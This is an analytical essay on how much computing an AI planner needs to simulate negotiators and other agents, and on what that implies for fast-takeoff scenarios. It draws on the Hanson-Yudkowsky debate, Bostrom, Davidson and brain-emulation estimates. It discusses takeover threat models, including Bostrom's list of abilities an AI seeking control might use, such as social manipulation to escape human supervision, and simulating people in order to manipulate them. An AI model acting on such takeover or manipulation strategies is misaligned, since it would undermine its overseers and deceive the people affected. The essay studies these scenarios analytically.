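# The computing cost of simulating other agents, and resource limits on fast AI takeoff

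## Planning around other agents, and what fast takeoff assumes

An artificial agent plans by predicting what each of its possible actions would lead to and choosing the one whose result it prefers. When the result depends on people or other AI systems, it has to predict their behavior too. For example, an AI system that buys steel for a manufacturer might have to choose one of forty draft messages to send to the seller's negotiator, who could accept, haggle or walk away. The price depends on the negotiator's reply, so the AI has to predict the reply to each draft before it can rank them.

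The computing needed to simulate other agents is relevant to an older argument about how quickly AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Scenarios in which this takes only days or months tend to assume that machines can predict what people will do and outmanoeuvre them. They also assume enough chips, electricity and laboratory time for everything else the machines are doing.

### Planning as search

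*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange of blog posts, mostly from 2008. In one post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Invention is a search through possible designs, and planning is a search through possible futures.

A planner of this sort takes each candidate action in turn, uses a model to predict what follows, and scores the outcome. One simulated run of the model, including the other agent's responses, is called a rollout.

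In chess, predicting the result of a move takes almost no computation, because the rules determine the resulting position. Planning takes a lot of computation because there are so many positions to consider. Yudkowsky contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM computer that searched the raw tree of moves, with Garry Kasparov, who searched a far smaller space because he understood its regularities.

The steel negotiation has an easy part of the same kind, in which the message arrives and the bill is the price times the tonnage. The hard part is predicting the negotiator's answer, which depends on her budget, her memory of last year's contract and her guess about the buyer's intentions. She may also do a good deal of planning herself before replying. A planner that predicted her by reproducing all that thought would have to repeat the computation for every draft it considered.

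### Simulation, approximation and emulation

An agent can predict another without simulating it exactly. Exact simulation means reproducing the other agent's computation closely enough that the output matches on every input. For example, a chess player who has the same version of an engine as the opponent, with the same settings and a single processor thread, can run the copy to a fixed depth and see the move that the opponent's machine will make, but the copy has to do as much computation as the original.

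An approximate model predicts an agent's output to some stated accuracy without reproducing the computation behind it. A bank's credit-scoring formula, for example, uses income and past debts to estimate whether a borrower will repay, without simulating the borrower's deliberations. The steel buyer could fit a similar formula to a few hundred old negotiations and make its forty predictions in well under a second, though some would be wrong.

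A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal dynamics of a particular brain at a chosen level of biological detail. For the negotiator, that might mean a scan of her neurons and their connections, plus equations for how signals pass between them. Nobody has built one of a human being. It would be an exact simulation only if the chosen level of detail left out nothing that changes her answers. If fatigue alters her judgment through chemistry that the emulation omits, it is an approximate model that still requires a great deal of computation.

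### What compute measures

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP per second measures hardware speed. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a common median estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain. Davidson put an Nvidia A100 chip at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and its rent at a dollar an hour, so ten chips would match the brain estimate for ten dollars an hour.

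On those figures, a minute of thought for each of the forty drafts comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about seven dollars. But the estimate is for how much computation might be enough to perform the same tasks as a brain. Simulating a particular person's brain accurately enough to predict what they will do could take vastly more.

AI developers use compute in several ways. They use training compute once per model, to create it by adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous set of examples. Inference compute, which Davidson calls runtime compute, runs the trained model, and every copy uses more of it for each minute it runs. Rollouts use inference compute. Developers also use compute for experiments, mostly trial training runs that show whether a new algorithm works.

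All of these can use the same chips. A laboratory that uses all its hardware to run AI researchers has none left to test their ideas.

### Where the fast version of takeoff came from

Takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Writers differ on how short a takeoff must be to count as fast. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* entry uses "hard takeoff" for one that lasts minutes, days or months, while other writers allow days at most. From here on, "fast takeoff" means one that takes days to months, as opposed to years or decades.

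Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea in late 2008 on the blog they shared. Hanson began by restating the claim he disputed, that a single computer might go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. According to that claim, this could happen because a machine can rewrite its entire source code, which people can't do to their brains, and it gets better at rewriting as it gets smarter.

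Yudkowsky's own case rested on what he called recursion. He argued that throughout history, whatever did the improving stayed nearly fixed. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not improve natural selection, and scientists built better instruments with the same brains as the first farmers. He compared this to an investor who spends the interest on a bond, whose total income grows linearly, y = m·t. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, growth is exponential, dy/dt = m·y. An AI that improves its own ability to improve itself has a much tighter feedback loop than that. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to die out or to produce explosive growth, because moderate growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

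Yudkowsky also described other routes to a sudden jump, including one through hardware. In this scenario, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the changes it has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many, which gives it ten thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky allowed that this might speed up its progress only tenfold, but that would still cut fifty years to five, before counting any further gains from the improvements themselves.

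Hanson took the claim to be more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or some sixty doublings, in roughly a week, and he thought such rates were wildly out of line with experience. Yudkowsky replied that he meant some years of work up to a critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had molecular nanotechnology. His argument would work as well with a two-year takeoff as with a one-week takeoff.

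That answered the arithmetic better than it answered Hanson's main complaint. Hanson said that dozens of factors in a real economy constantly speed one another up, but other effects damp these loops, so growth is usually steady and exponential. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to help build better tools, and in 1968 showed the public the mouse and hypertext. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later. In Hanson's view, useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and a team with a few great insights doesn't get far ahead of everyone else.

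Yudkowsky granted that physics limits what finite hardware can do and how much hardware anyone can assemble in a given time. He set these limits aside because they would not change his prediction if they were very far above the human brain. Whether they are that high is a quantitative question, and he doubted that anyone could calculate the path of a takeoff in advance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, sets out his equation:

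rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom's equation says that the rate at which a system gets smarter equals optimization power, the effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, which is how little it improves for a given effort. The equation is true by definition, so any argument for a fast takeoff depends on how the two quantities behave. Bostrom expected effort to rise as a promising system attracted money, and to rise faster after "crossover", when the system itself does most of the work of improving it. Recalcitrance might also fall, since a project could buy more hardware or have its AI read the whole internet.

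The guide's example suggests how far away crossover can be. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 percent of its time. Its next round of improvements would come 1.0005 times as fast. One participant in the group asked why an AI would reach human level without having read most of the internet on the way. This objection looks stronger now, because developers train language models on huge quantities of web text from the start, so the models can't make a later jump by gaining the same advantage again.

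Davidson later tried to quantify takeoff in a study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In the study's summary, he starts takeoff at a different point, when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and ends it when AI could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year. "Automate" also requires enough inference compute to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace everyone who does the task.

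Davidson measures the gap in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a task by a factor of ten, effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips. His best guess is that training the 100 percent system takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20 percent system, though he finds anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. In a simple calculation, growth in human investment alone would close the gap in about eight years, or about twelve once he includes more of the bottlenecks. If the AI takes over part of the research, the estimate falls to five years. When he samples the uncertain inputs at random many times, the median is about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

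Davidson's three-year estimate doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because it covers the period before AI reaches human level, and Bostrom measures takeoff from that point on. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year, because human-level AI would multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold. His framework leaves out data and the delays in putting new systems to use, so it can't show how much those would slow progress.

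### What such scenarios assume

Different stories of fast takeoff assume much the same abilities. They require a great many copies of the AI, all thinking quickly. Yudkowsky imagined a successful AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, and he noted that processors cycle about two billion times a second while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. Each copy needs a chip, power, and enough memory to hold the model.

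The copies must then improve their own design rapidly. If they can tell by reasoning which ideas will work, they need little besides inference compute. Human AI researchers mostly can't tell without running experiments.

The AI needs to predict people accurately when it deals with the outside world. *Superintelligence 8*, the same reading group's guide to a later chapter, lists abilities that Bostrom thought would matter to an AI seeking control, including strategizing against opposition and social manipulation, for instance to win support or escape human supervision. Both require a good idea of how people will respond, as the steel negotiation did, but here the AI would have to predict governments and rival firms instead of one person.

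Finally, the scenarios assume that the AI can design new technology with few experiments. Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind would do more than a human with less sensory data and fewer computing operations. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that science and engineering projects do not take hours or days, though it allows that much faster minds might change this somewhat. Yudkowsky thought that cutting out red herrings, stubbornness and other waste would make science at least a thousand times faster, but he was referring to "the cognitive part of the process". If a project is nine-tenths thinking and one-tenth waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only about ten times faster.

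How much compute does an agent need to model the others it plans around, and what do finite chips, energy, memory and experiments allow a fast-improving AI to do? Modelling overhead measures the first. It is the agent's total compute divided by what it would use if it modelled nobody else, and it depends heavily on whether an approximate model that needs little compute can stand in for the other mind. The two questions are connected because a chip being used to predict a negotiator can't test a new algorithm at the same time. *AI 2027*, a detailed takeoff scenario from 2025, gives enough figures to examine both questions in a single case.

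## Running another agent inside a plan

Suppose the steel seller uses an AI negotiator, and the buyer's AI has a working copy of it. The buyer can find out how the negotiator would answer a draft by sending the draft to the copy, but each run takes as much computation as the original would use to answer.

### The overhead formula

Let c_A be the compute the planning agent spends on its own thinking per decision, and c_B the compute needed to run the other agent's response once. The planner considers N candidate plans and simulates the other agent's response to each one S times, because the same message can get different answers. Only a share f of the planner's decisions depend on the other agent.

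Over D decisions, the planner spends D·c_A on its own thinking and f·D·N·S·c_B on running the other agent. Dividing the total by D·c_A gives the modelling overhead, m:

m = (D·c_A + f·D·N·S·c_B) / (D·c_A) = 1 + f·N·S·c_B/c_A

If the other agent uses as much computing as the planner (c_B = c_A) and the planner runs it once per decision, m is 2. This doubles the computing needed, which twice as many chips would supply. Search makes m much larger. Running the other agent once for each of forty drafts raises m to 41, and running it twenty times for each draft raises m to 801. If only one decision in a hundred depends on the negotiator, m falls from 801 to 9.

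The formula treats c_A as fixed, but a planner that writes its own drafts does more thinking when it writes more of them. Suppose that writing and scoring a draft takes g FLOP, and that the planner does no other thinking. Then c_A = N·g, the N cancels, and m = 1 + f·S·c_B/g. Writing more drafts still increases the total computation, but not the ratio m. The overhead is then large only if a draft takes much less computation to write and score than the other side spends on answering it. This is fairly common in negotiation, where a two-line offer can lead to long deliberation.

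The number of samples, S, depends on how precise the planner's estimate needs to be. The planner needs more than one sample because systems built on language models usually choose their words partly at random. It may also need to try several guesses about the negotiator's budget. If the negotiator accepts a certain draft half the time, twenty runs estimate that rate with a standard error of √(0.25/20), or about 11 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes 2,500 runs.

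Choosing the best of many drafts makes this worse. Suppose there are 1,000 drafts, each with a 50 percent chance of acceptance. After twenty runs of each, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one draft has been accepted at least seventeen times. The planner would then think it had found a message that works 85 percent of the time, when the true rate is 50 percent. It can guard against this error by running the leading drafts again, which takes more rollouts.

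### Looking several turns ahead

Negotiations usually take more than one exchange. If the planner has b options at each turn and looks H turns ahead, it could send b^H different sequences of messages. If it searches them all, N = b^H in the formula. Ten options per turn make 1,000 sequences over three turns and a million over six. Forty options per turn make about a hundred million over five turns.

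Many of these sequences start the same way, so the planner can save the copy's state after each message and continue from there. It then needs b + b² + … + b^H replies, which for ten options and three turns is 1,110 instead of 3,000. But b^H makes up most of that sum, so the total still grows exponentially with H.

If the other agent's replies are random and the planner works out a separate follow-up for each of S possible replies, every turn multiplies the number of branches by b·S. With b = 10 options and S = 20 sampled replies, the number of branches grows 200-fold each turn and reaches eight million after three turns.

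Practical planners avoid exhaustive search when they can. Chess programs use a method called alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that cannot change the choice of move. In the best case, this cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root. A negotiating planner could follow only the three most promising messages at each turn, which leaves 729 sequences over six turns instead of a million. But it needs a way to tell which messages are promising before it has run the copy on them, and it may discard the best plan.

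### Twenty thousand rollouts

Say the buyer considers 1,000 messages, samples the negotiator's response to each one 20 times, and looks only one turn ahead. Each response is 2,000 tokens long, including any private reasoning. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write. At 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token:

1,000 × 20 = 20,000 rollouts

20,000 × 2,000 = 4 × 10⁷ tokens

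4 × 10⁷ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A single chip that does 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second would need 40,000 seconds for this, or about eleven hours.

The figure for FLOP per token comes from the middle of a range for OpenAI's GPT-5. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token. Each parameter takes two FLOP, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. Across that range, the example takes between 4 and 22 hours.

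The chip's speed is also plausible. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware for running models had the computing capacity of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could do around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. That is 2.4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip. At that speed, one chip would take fourteen hours instead of eleven, and the whole fleet could finish the job in about a tenth of a second. At GPT-5's price of ten dollars per million output tokens, the 40 million tokens would cost $400.

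The example doesn't count the tokens the copy has to read. If the copy needs 8,000 tokens of past correspondence to answer like the real negotiator, and the planner feeds them in again for every rollout, the copy processes 160 million extra tokens, four times as many as the replies contain. Language-model software can avoid most of this extra processing by processing the shared history once, storing the intermediate results, and reusing them for every draft.

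FLOP counts are only a rough guide to how long all this takes, because moving data usually takes longer than arithmetic when a model is writing. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Serving many requests together helps because one fetch then does for all of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this process in detail for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. After fitting its calculations to measured runs, Epoch AI estimated that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could write about 400,000 tokens per second, given requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At that rate, the rack would write 40 million tokens in about 100 seconds, using about two chip-hours.

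The capacity to run AI agents can also grow faster than compute. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with only a 2.6-fold increase in compute. An estimate in FLOP can therefore overstate how demanding rollouts will be on newer systems.

Twenty thousand rollouts suit this hardware well because they can run in parallel. The replies within each rollout have to be generated in order, since the negotiator's second reply depends on the first. Epoch AI assumed that users would want at least 35 tokens per second. At that speed, a 2,000-token reply takes 57 seconds, and six in a row take nearly six minutes. Adding chips lets the planner run more rollouts in that time but doesn't make each one finish sooner.

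To calculate m for this example, we need a figure for the buyer's own thinking. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour. If the buyer's AI uses that many tokens to think about its purchase, with a model of the same size, then 40 million tokens of rollouts give an m between 41 and 401 for that decision. If one decision in a hundred needs these rollouts and the others need none, the average m is between 1.4 and 5.

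A high overhead can still be worth paying. On a million-dollar steel order, the $400 pays for itself if it lowers the price by 0.04 percent, but it would not be worth spending on a fifty-dollar box of bolts. The $400 is also proportional to c_B, and on the brain estimate used earlier, a minute of human thought takes a hundred times as many FLOP as one of these replies.

### Is there a faster way to the same answer?

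These figures all assume that the planner must do all of the other agent's computation. Computer scientists have studied when this is necessary, mostly using Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer that read and write symbols on one or more tapes, one step at a time.

Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can take a description of any other machine and reproduce what it does. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that this needs little extra time. A universal machine with two tapes can reproduce t steps of a machine with any number of tapes in at most about t·log t steps, times a constant that depends on the machine it is imitating. For a computation of 10¹⁹ steps, the logarithm (in base 2) is about 63. A copy that runs on the same kind of chip as the original avoids this logarithmic slowdown. Anyone who has another agent's program can therefore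 predict it by exact simulation, using not much more computation than the agent itself uses.

The time hierarchy theorem sets a lower limit on how long some computations take. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the original version in 1965. In its sharper form, for any reasonable time limit t, there are yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, but that no Turing machine can solve in much fewer than t/log t steps.

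The proof constructs a program D that takes the text of any program P, runs P on that same text for up to about t/log t steps, and gives the opposite of P's answer. The overhead of universal simulation brings D's total to about t steps. Suppose P is a shortcut that always gives D's answers within the shorter limit. When D is given the text of P, padded if necessary so that the time limit is long enough for P to finish, it runs P to the end and returns the opposite answer, so P is wrong in that case. The same argument applies to every proposed shortcut.

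A simulation's memory use can be reduced more than its running time. Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine can run in memory proportional to √(t·log t). The best general result for the previous fifty years was t/log t, and many computer scientists had believed such a large saving was impossible. Ignoring constant factors, a trillion steps would need about six million units of memory under the new formula, compared with 25 billion under the old one.

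Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. Working out what happened in one block requires only the results of a few earlier blocks, each of which depends on a few earlier ones, so the computation can be drawn as a tree with the final answer at its root. The obvious way to evaluate the tree keeps a block's worth of results at every level. There are about t/b levels, so this takes b × t/b = t units of memory and saves no memory. James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found a method that needs only about b + (t/b)·log b units. Setting b to about √(t·log t) balances the two terms and gives the new bound.

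The method saves memory by recomputing blocks instead of storing their results. The tree for a trillion-step computation would have more than 100,000 levels, with at least two branches at most of them, so the amount of repeated work would be astronomical and the method would be impractical for simulating a negotiator. The memory language models need is already far smaller than the number of steps they take. In Epoch AI's example, all the rollouts on a rack share the 500 gigabytes of Kimi K2.6's parameters, and the stored results for each 8,000-token history add only about 280 megabytes.

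Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is broader than these theorems, and less of it has been proven. A process is irreducible if no method can find its state after n steps with substantially less work than running all n steps. His standard examples are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule.

In the cellular automaton Wolfram calls Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From a single black cell, the rule soon produces an intricate pattern of nested triangles. We can still find the colour of any cell without running the rule, because it depends on whether a certain binomial coefficient is odd or even, and we can tell that from binary digits. For the billionth row, this means comparing two thirty-digit binary numbers instead of computing a billion rows.

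Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. A cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. The middle column of the resulting pattern looks random, and Wolfram believed the rule was irreducible. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in that column takes at least about n steps of computation, so he still considered the question open. It would be hard to guess from the two rules alone which one has the shortcut.

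### Why the theorems don't settle the cost

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems have no big shortcut, but its proof uses D, a program built for the purpose. A steel negotiator may be nothing like D, so the theorems don't show that predicting an agent that thinks for an hour takes an hour of computing.

A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop does a billion additions when n is a billion. Anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can predict its output with one addition, one multiplication and one division. Similarly, a negotiator might run an elaborate market analysis and then accept any offer above $700 a ton, whatever the analysis found. The analysis may take a lot of computation, but predicting the negotiator's response takes one comparison.

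Williams proves a lower bound with the same limitation. Deciding whether a given program halts on a given input within a given amount of memory takes time that grows nearly as the square of the length of the problem's description. This bound applies to a method that must handle every program correctly, but individual cases can be easy, such as a program whose first instruction is to halt.

These results also describe only how computation grows as inputs get longer without limit, ignoring constant factors. They allow for a predictor that does a thousandth of the negotiator's work, or a table of forty answers for forty drafts, although someone has to fill in the table first. If the buyer deals with the same system every week, it can run the copy once on common offers, save the answers, and reuse them over a year of purchases.

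The theorems are also about exact answers, but the buyer rarely needs the negotiator's exact words. It may only need to know whether she will accept, or which of two drafts she would like better, and it can tolerate some mistakes. It can also favor plans that work whatever she says, such as getting offers from three other mills, which reduces the share of decisions, f, that need a prediction.

None of this shows that a shortcut exists for a given agent, or that finding it would take less computation than it saves. The loop that adds up numbers is easy to predict because someone already worked out the formula. A trained neural network with hundreds of billions of parameters may have regularities in its behavior that nobody has found. The theorems don't settle how much computation it takes to predict such a network, which is an empirical question.

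### The argument over "Dreams of AIXI"

Two people argued about this at length in the comments on the LessWrong post "Dreams of AIXI". AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. It predicts by considering every program that could have produced its observations, giving more weight to shorter programs. No real computer can run it. The post's author thought real agents would simulate the world, including other minds, in more and more detail as they got closer to this ideal.

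He argued that a perfect simulation of a physical system needs at least as much energy and time as the system itself, and a quantum computer with at least as many quantum bits, and that even a superintelligence could not avoid these requirements. As evidence, he pointed to engineers, who simulate a graphics chip with three billion transistors in great detail and still can't be certain that it works until they build it.

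His opponent agreed that no general method predicts arbitrary programs faster than running them, but thought this had little bearing on what a superintelligence would do. People who design programs pick ones they can understand and avoid the vast number they couldn't. A careful programmer can know, without running a program, that it sorts a list. To demonstrate this, the opponent posted a few lines of code that added up a list of numbers, said he had never run them, and offered ten dollars to anyone who could find an input that made them fail.

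Another reader promptly found one. If the list is circular, so that its end leads back to its beginning, the program never stops. The first commenter fairly replied that the reader had also found the flaw by thinking, without running the program. This supports his claim that one can learn a lot about a program without executing it. But a confident prediction can still miss a case, even in a program only a few lines long.

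The author answered that his opponent was talking about a different problem. Proving that a program behaves properly on every input can be far harder than seeing what it does on one. An aircraft designer who wants to know how a wing performs at 20,000 feet can simulate that one condition. The planner in the steel example is in a similar position, because it needs answers only about particular drafts.

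They also disagreed about how much detail anyone would want in a simulation. The opponent asked why it wouldn't be enough to know that a chess program follows the rules and wins. The author replied that with a perfect simulation of the program, he could write a better one in a few more lines. He added that if he could simulate his opponent, he would test millions of possible comments on the simulation and post the one that changed its mind, but he didn't have enough computing power.

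The overhead formula gives the compute he would need. For a million comments, with one run each and a reader who thinks as hard as the writer, m is 1,000,001. The chess example has the same problem on a smaller scale, since seeing the opponent's answer to each of thirty legal moves takes thirty full runs of the copied engine. If both sides have the same hardware and time limit, the copy can't think about each reply for as long as the original, so it may not give the same move. Knowing the opponent's answers is valuable, as the author said, but it makes a player stronger only if they have much more compute.

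His claim about physical resources is also weaker for programs than for matter. A copy of an AI negotiator can do the same calculation in less time on a faster chip, or with less energy on a more efficient one. The number of operations stays the same as long as the copy follows the original step by step.

The other side's case depends heavily on the idea that designers choose programs they understand. That idea fits a sorting routine but not a person, whom nobody designed, or a modern language model, whose developers choose the training process and then have to test the model to find out how it behaves. Running such a system is often the most reliable way to learn what it does in a new situation. A planner might still do so very rarely, because it can first narrow its options with methods that need less computation.

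Suppose the steel buyer has some quick way to reject 990 of its 1,000 messages. It then runs the copy twenty times on each of the remaining ten, for 200 rollouts instead of 20,000. Not counting the first pass, these rollouts take 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or under seven minutes on the chip that would have needed eleven hours for all 20,000.

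## What simulating a human being would take

If the steel seller's negotiator is a person, the buyer has no program to copy. The buyer could run an artificial mind of roughly human ability, brief it on the seller's position, and see how that mind answers each draft. Or the buyer could try to run a copy of the negotiator's own brain. The earlier estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second applies only to the first approach.

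### Matching what a brain can do

For Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith investigated how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimating this.

The method Carlsmith trusted most counts signals between neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a branching fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that crosses a synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thought a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Working out whether each neuron fires takes a similar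 amount of computation. He thought learning would probably fit within the same range and slower chemical signals would add comparatively little.

The second method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. One image-recognition network uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at ten pictures a second, which is about as fast as people recognise images. If fully human performance takes a hundred times as much, and the task occupies between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain, then the whole brain needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Carlsmith called these inputs "very made-up". His similar calculations from the retina gave 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, depending on which retina model he scaled up.

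His third method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts. An ideal computer using the same power and erasing one bit per FLOP could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Matching the brain could take more than this, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP, and in theory a computer can calculate while erasing very few bits. Even so, several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

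The fourth method compares the flow of information in the brain with the flow in computers. One comparison suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP per second or less, and another suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith hadn't checked either closely.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. He compared his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a better design might use fewer. At 35 tokens a second, the language model in the earlier example uses about 10¹³ FLOP per second, the bottom of his main range.

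A computer with enough processing power would also need the right software, which could be very hard to write or train. As Carlsmith noted in the full Open Philanthropy report, a computer's arithmetic units sit idle if it has too little memory or moves data too slowly.

A system that matched human ability at every task might still respond to the buyer's draft differently than the seller's negotiator would, just as another competent negotiator might.

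### Levels of detail

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, because a diary records only a tiny part of what is in a brain. The computing power a brain emulation needs depends on how much of the process behind a person's answers it reproduces.

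The simplest common model treats a neuron as a single point with one changing voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards a resting level between signals. The neuron fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from 1952, adds equations for the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, which lets it reproduce the shape of each voltage spike. Multi-compartment models divide the neuron into connected pieces, each with its own channels, because a branch of a neuron can do some processing before the signal reaches the cell body. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, though some models use thousands.

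The table multiplies the report's figures for one neuron by the 86 billion in a human brain. The last row assumes that five compartments take five times as much computation as one.

| Neuron model | FLOP per millisecond, one neuron | FLOP per second, all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Single point | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | a few hundred to over 1,000 | about 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
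| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | roughly 1,000 to 5,000 | about 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁷ |

These figures leave out the synapses, which usually account for most of the computation. Simulation software typically updates every synapse at fixed intervals of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1 to 10 FLOP per update, the total is 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The *State of Brain Emulation 2025* website puts a human-scale emulation at about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

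That is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, and updating on a clock can account for most of the gap. Carlsmith counted computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which on his figures happens at most about once a second. Event-driven software works the same way, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it could reduce the compute needed by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. The saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once, because the computer must track all the events. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are also hard to run this way because their voltages change continuously.

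Even the five-compartment model leaves out hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories. An emulation at this level might produce one reply, but it couldn't learn from a negotiation that lasted weeks. Adding detail would also take more computation. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, the neurons alone would need 10¹⁹ FLOP per second or more. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) speculate that learning and the branching structure of neurons may eventually make neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses.

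Molecular dynamics, the finest level of simulation, follows individual atoms. On the fastest machines, these simulations cover a few microseconds at most, while the ion channels they study often operate over milliseconds to seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect such simulations to help mainly by supplying numbers for simpler models.

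Nobody knows which level is enough to reproduce a person's decisions. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation with estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP per second. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the requirement radically uncertain. They propose settling it with experiments on worms, fish larvae and flies, whose brains are small enough to measure thoroughly.

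### Memory and data movement

A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and one modern graphics chip, or GPU, could run an emulation of its brain. A mouse has about 70 million. The research team estimates on its website that emulating a mouse brain needs 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and one or two terabytes of memory. It puts the memory requirement for a human brain at one to three petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes). The chips have to hold this data in fast memory because the state of the neurons and synapses keeps changing.

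Holding a human emulation in memory would take between 12,500 and 37,500 Nvidia H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. The arithmetic would take about 33,000, at 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each. But if the emulation runs on a fixed clock, the chips also have to read its one to three petabytes of data 10,000 times a second. An H100 reads about three terabytes a second, so this would take between three and ten million chips, at least a hundred times as many as for the arithmetic. Event-driven software avoids most of that reading, but it still has to keep the whole brain in memory, including inactive synapses.

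The chips must also exchange spikes. A neuron can connect to thousands of others across the brain, so its signals may have to reach many chips before the simulation can continue. Faster arithmetic doesn't speed up this exchange, and bandwidth has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that is about a 240-fold increase in computing speed, tenfold in memory bandwidth and fivefold in bandwidth between chips.

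The largest simulations so far ran much slower than a real brain. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K supercomputer. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University, later simulated 86 billion simple point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 GPUs, at 65 to 119 times slower than real time depending on how often the neurons fired.

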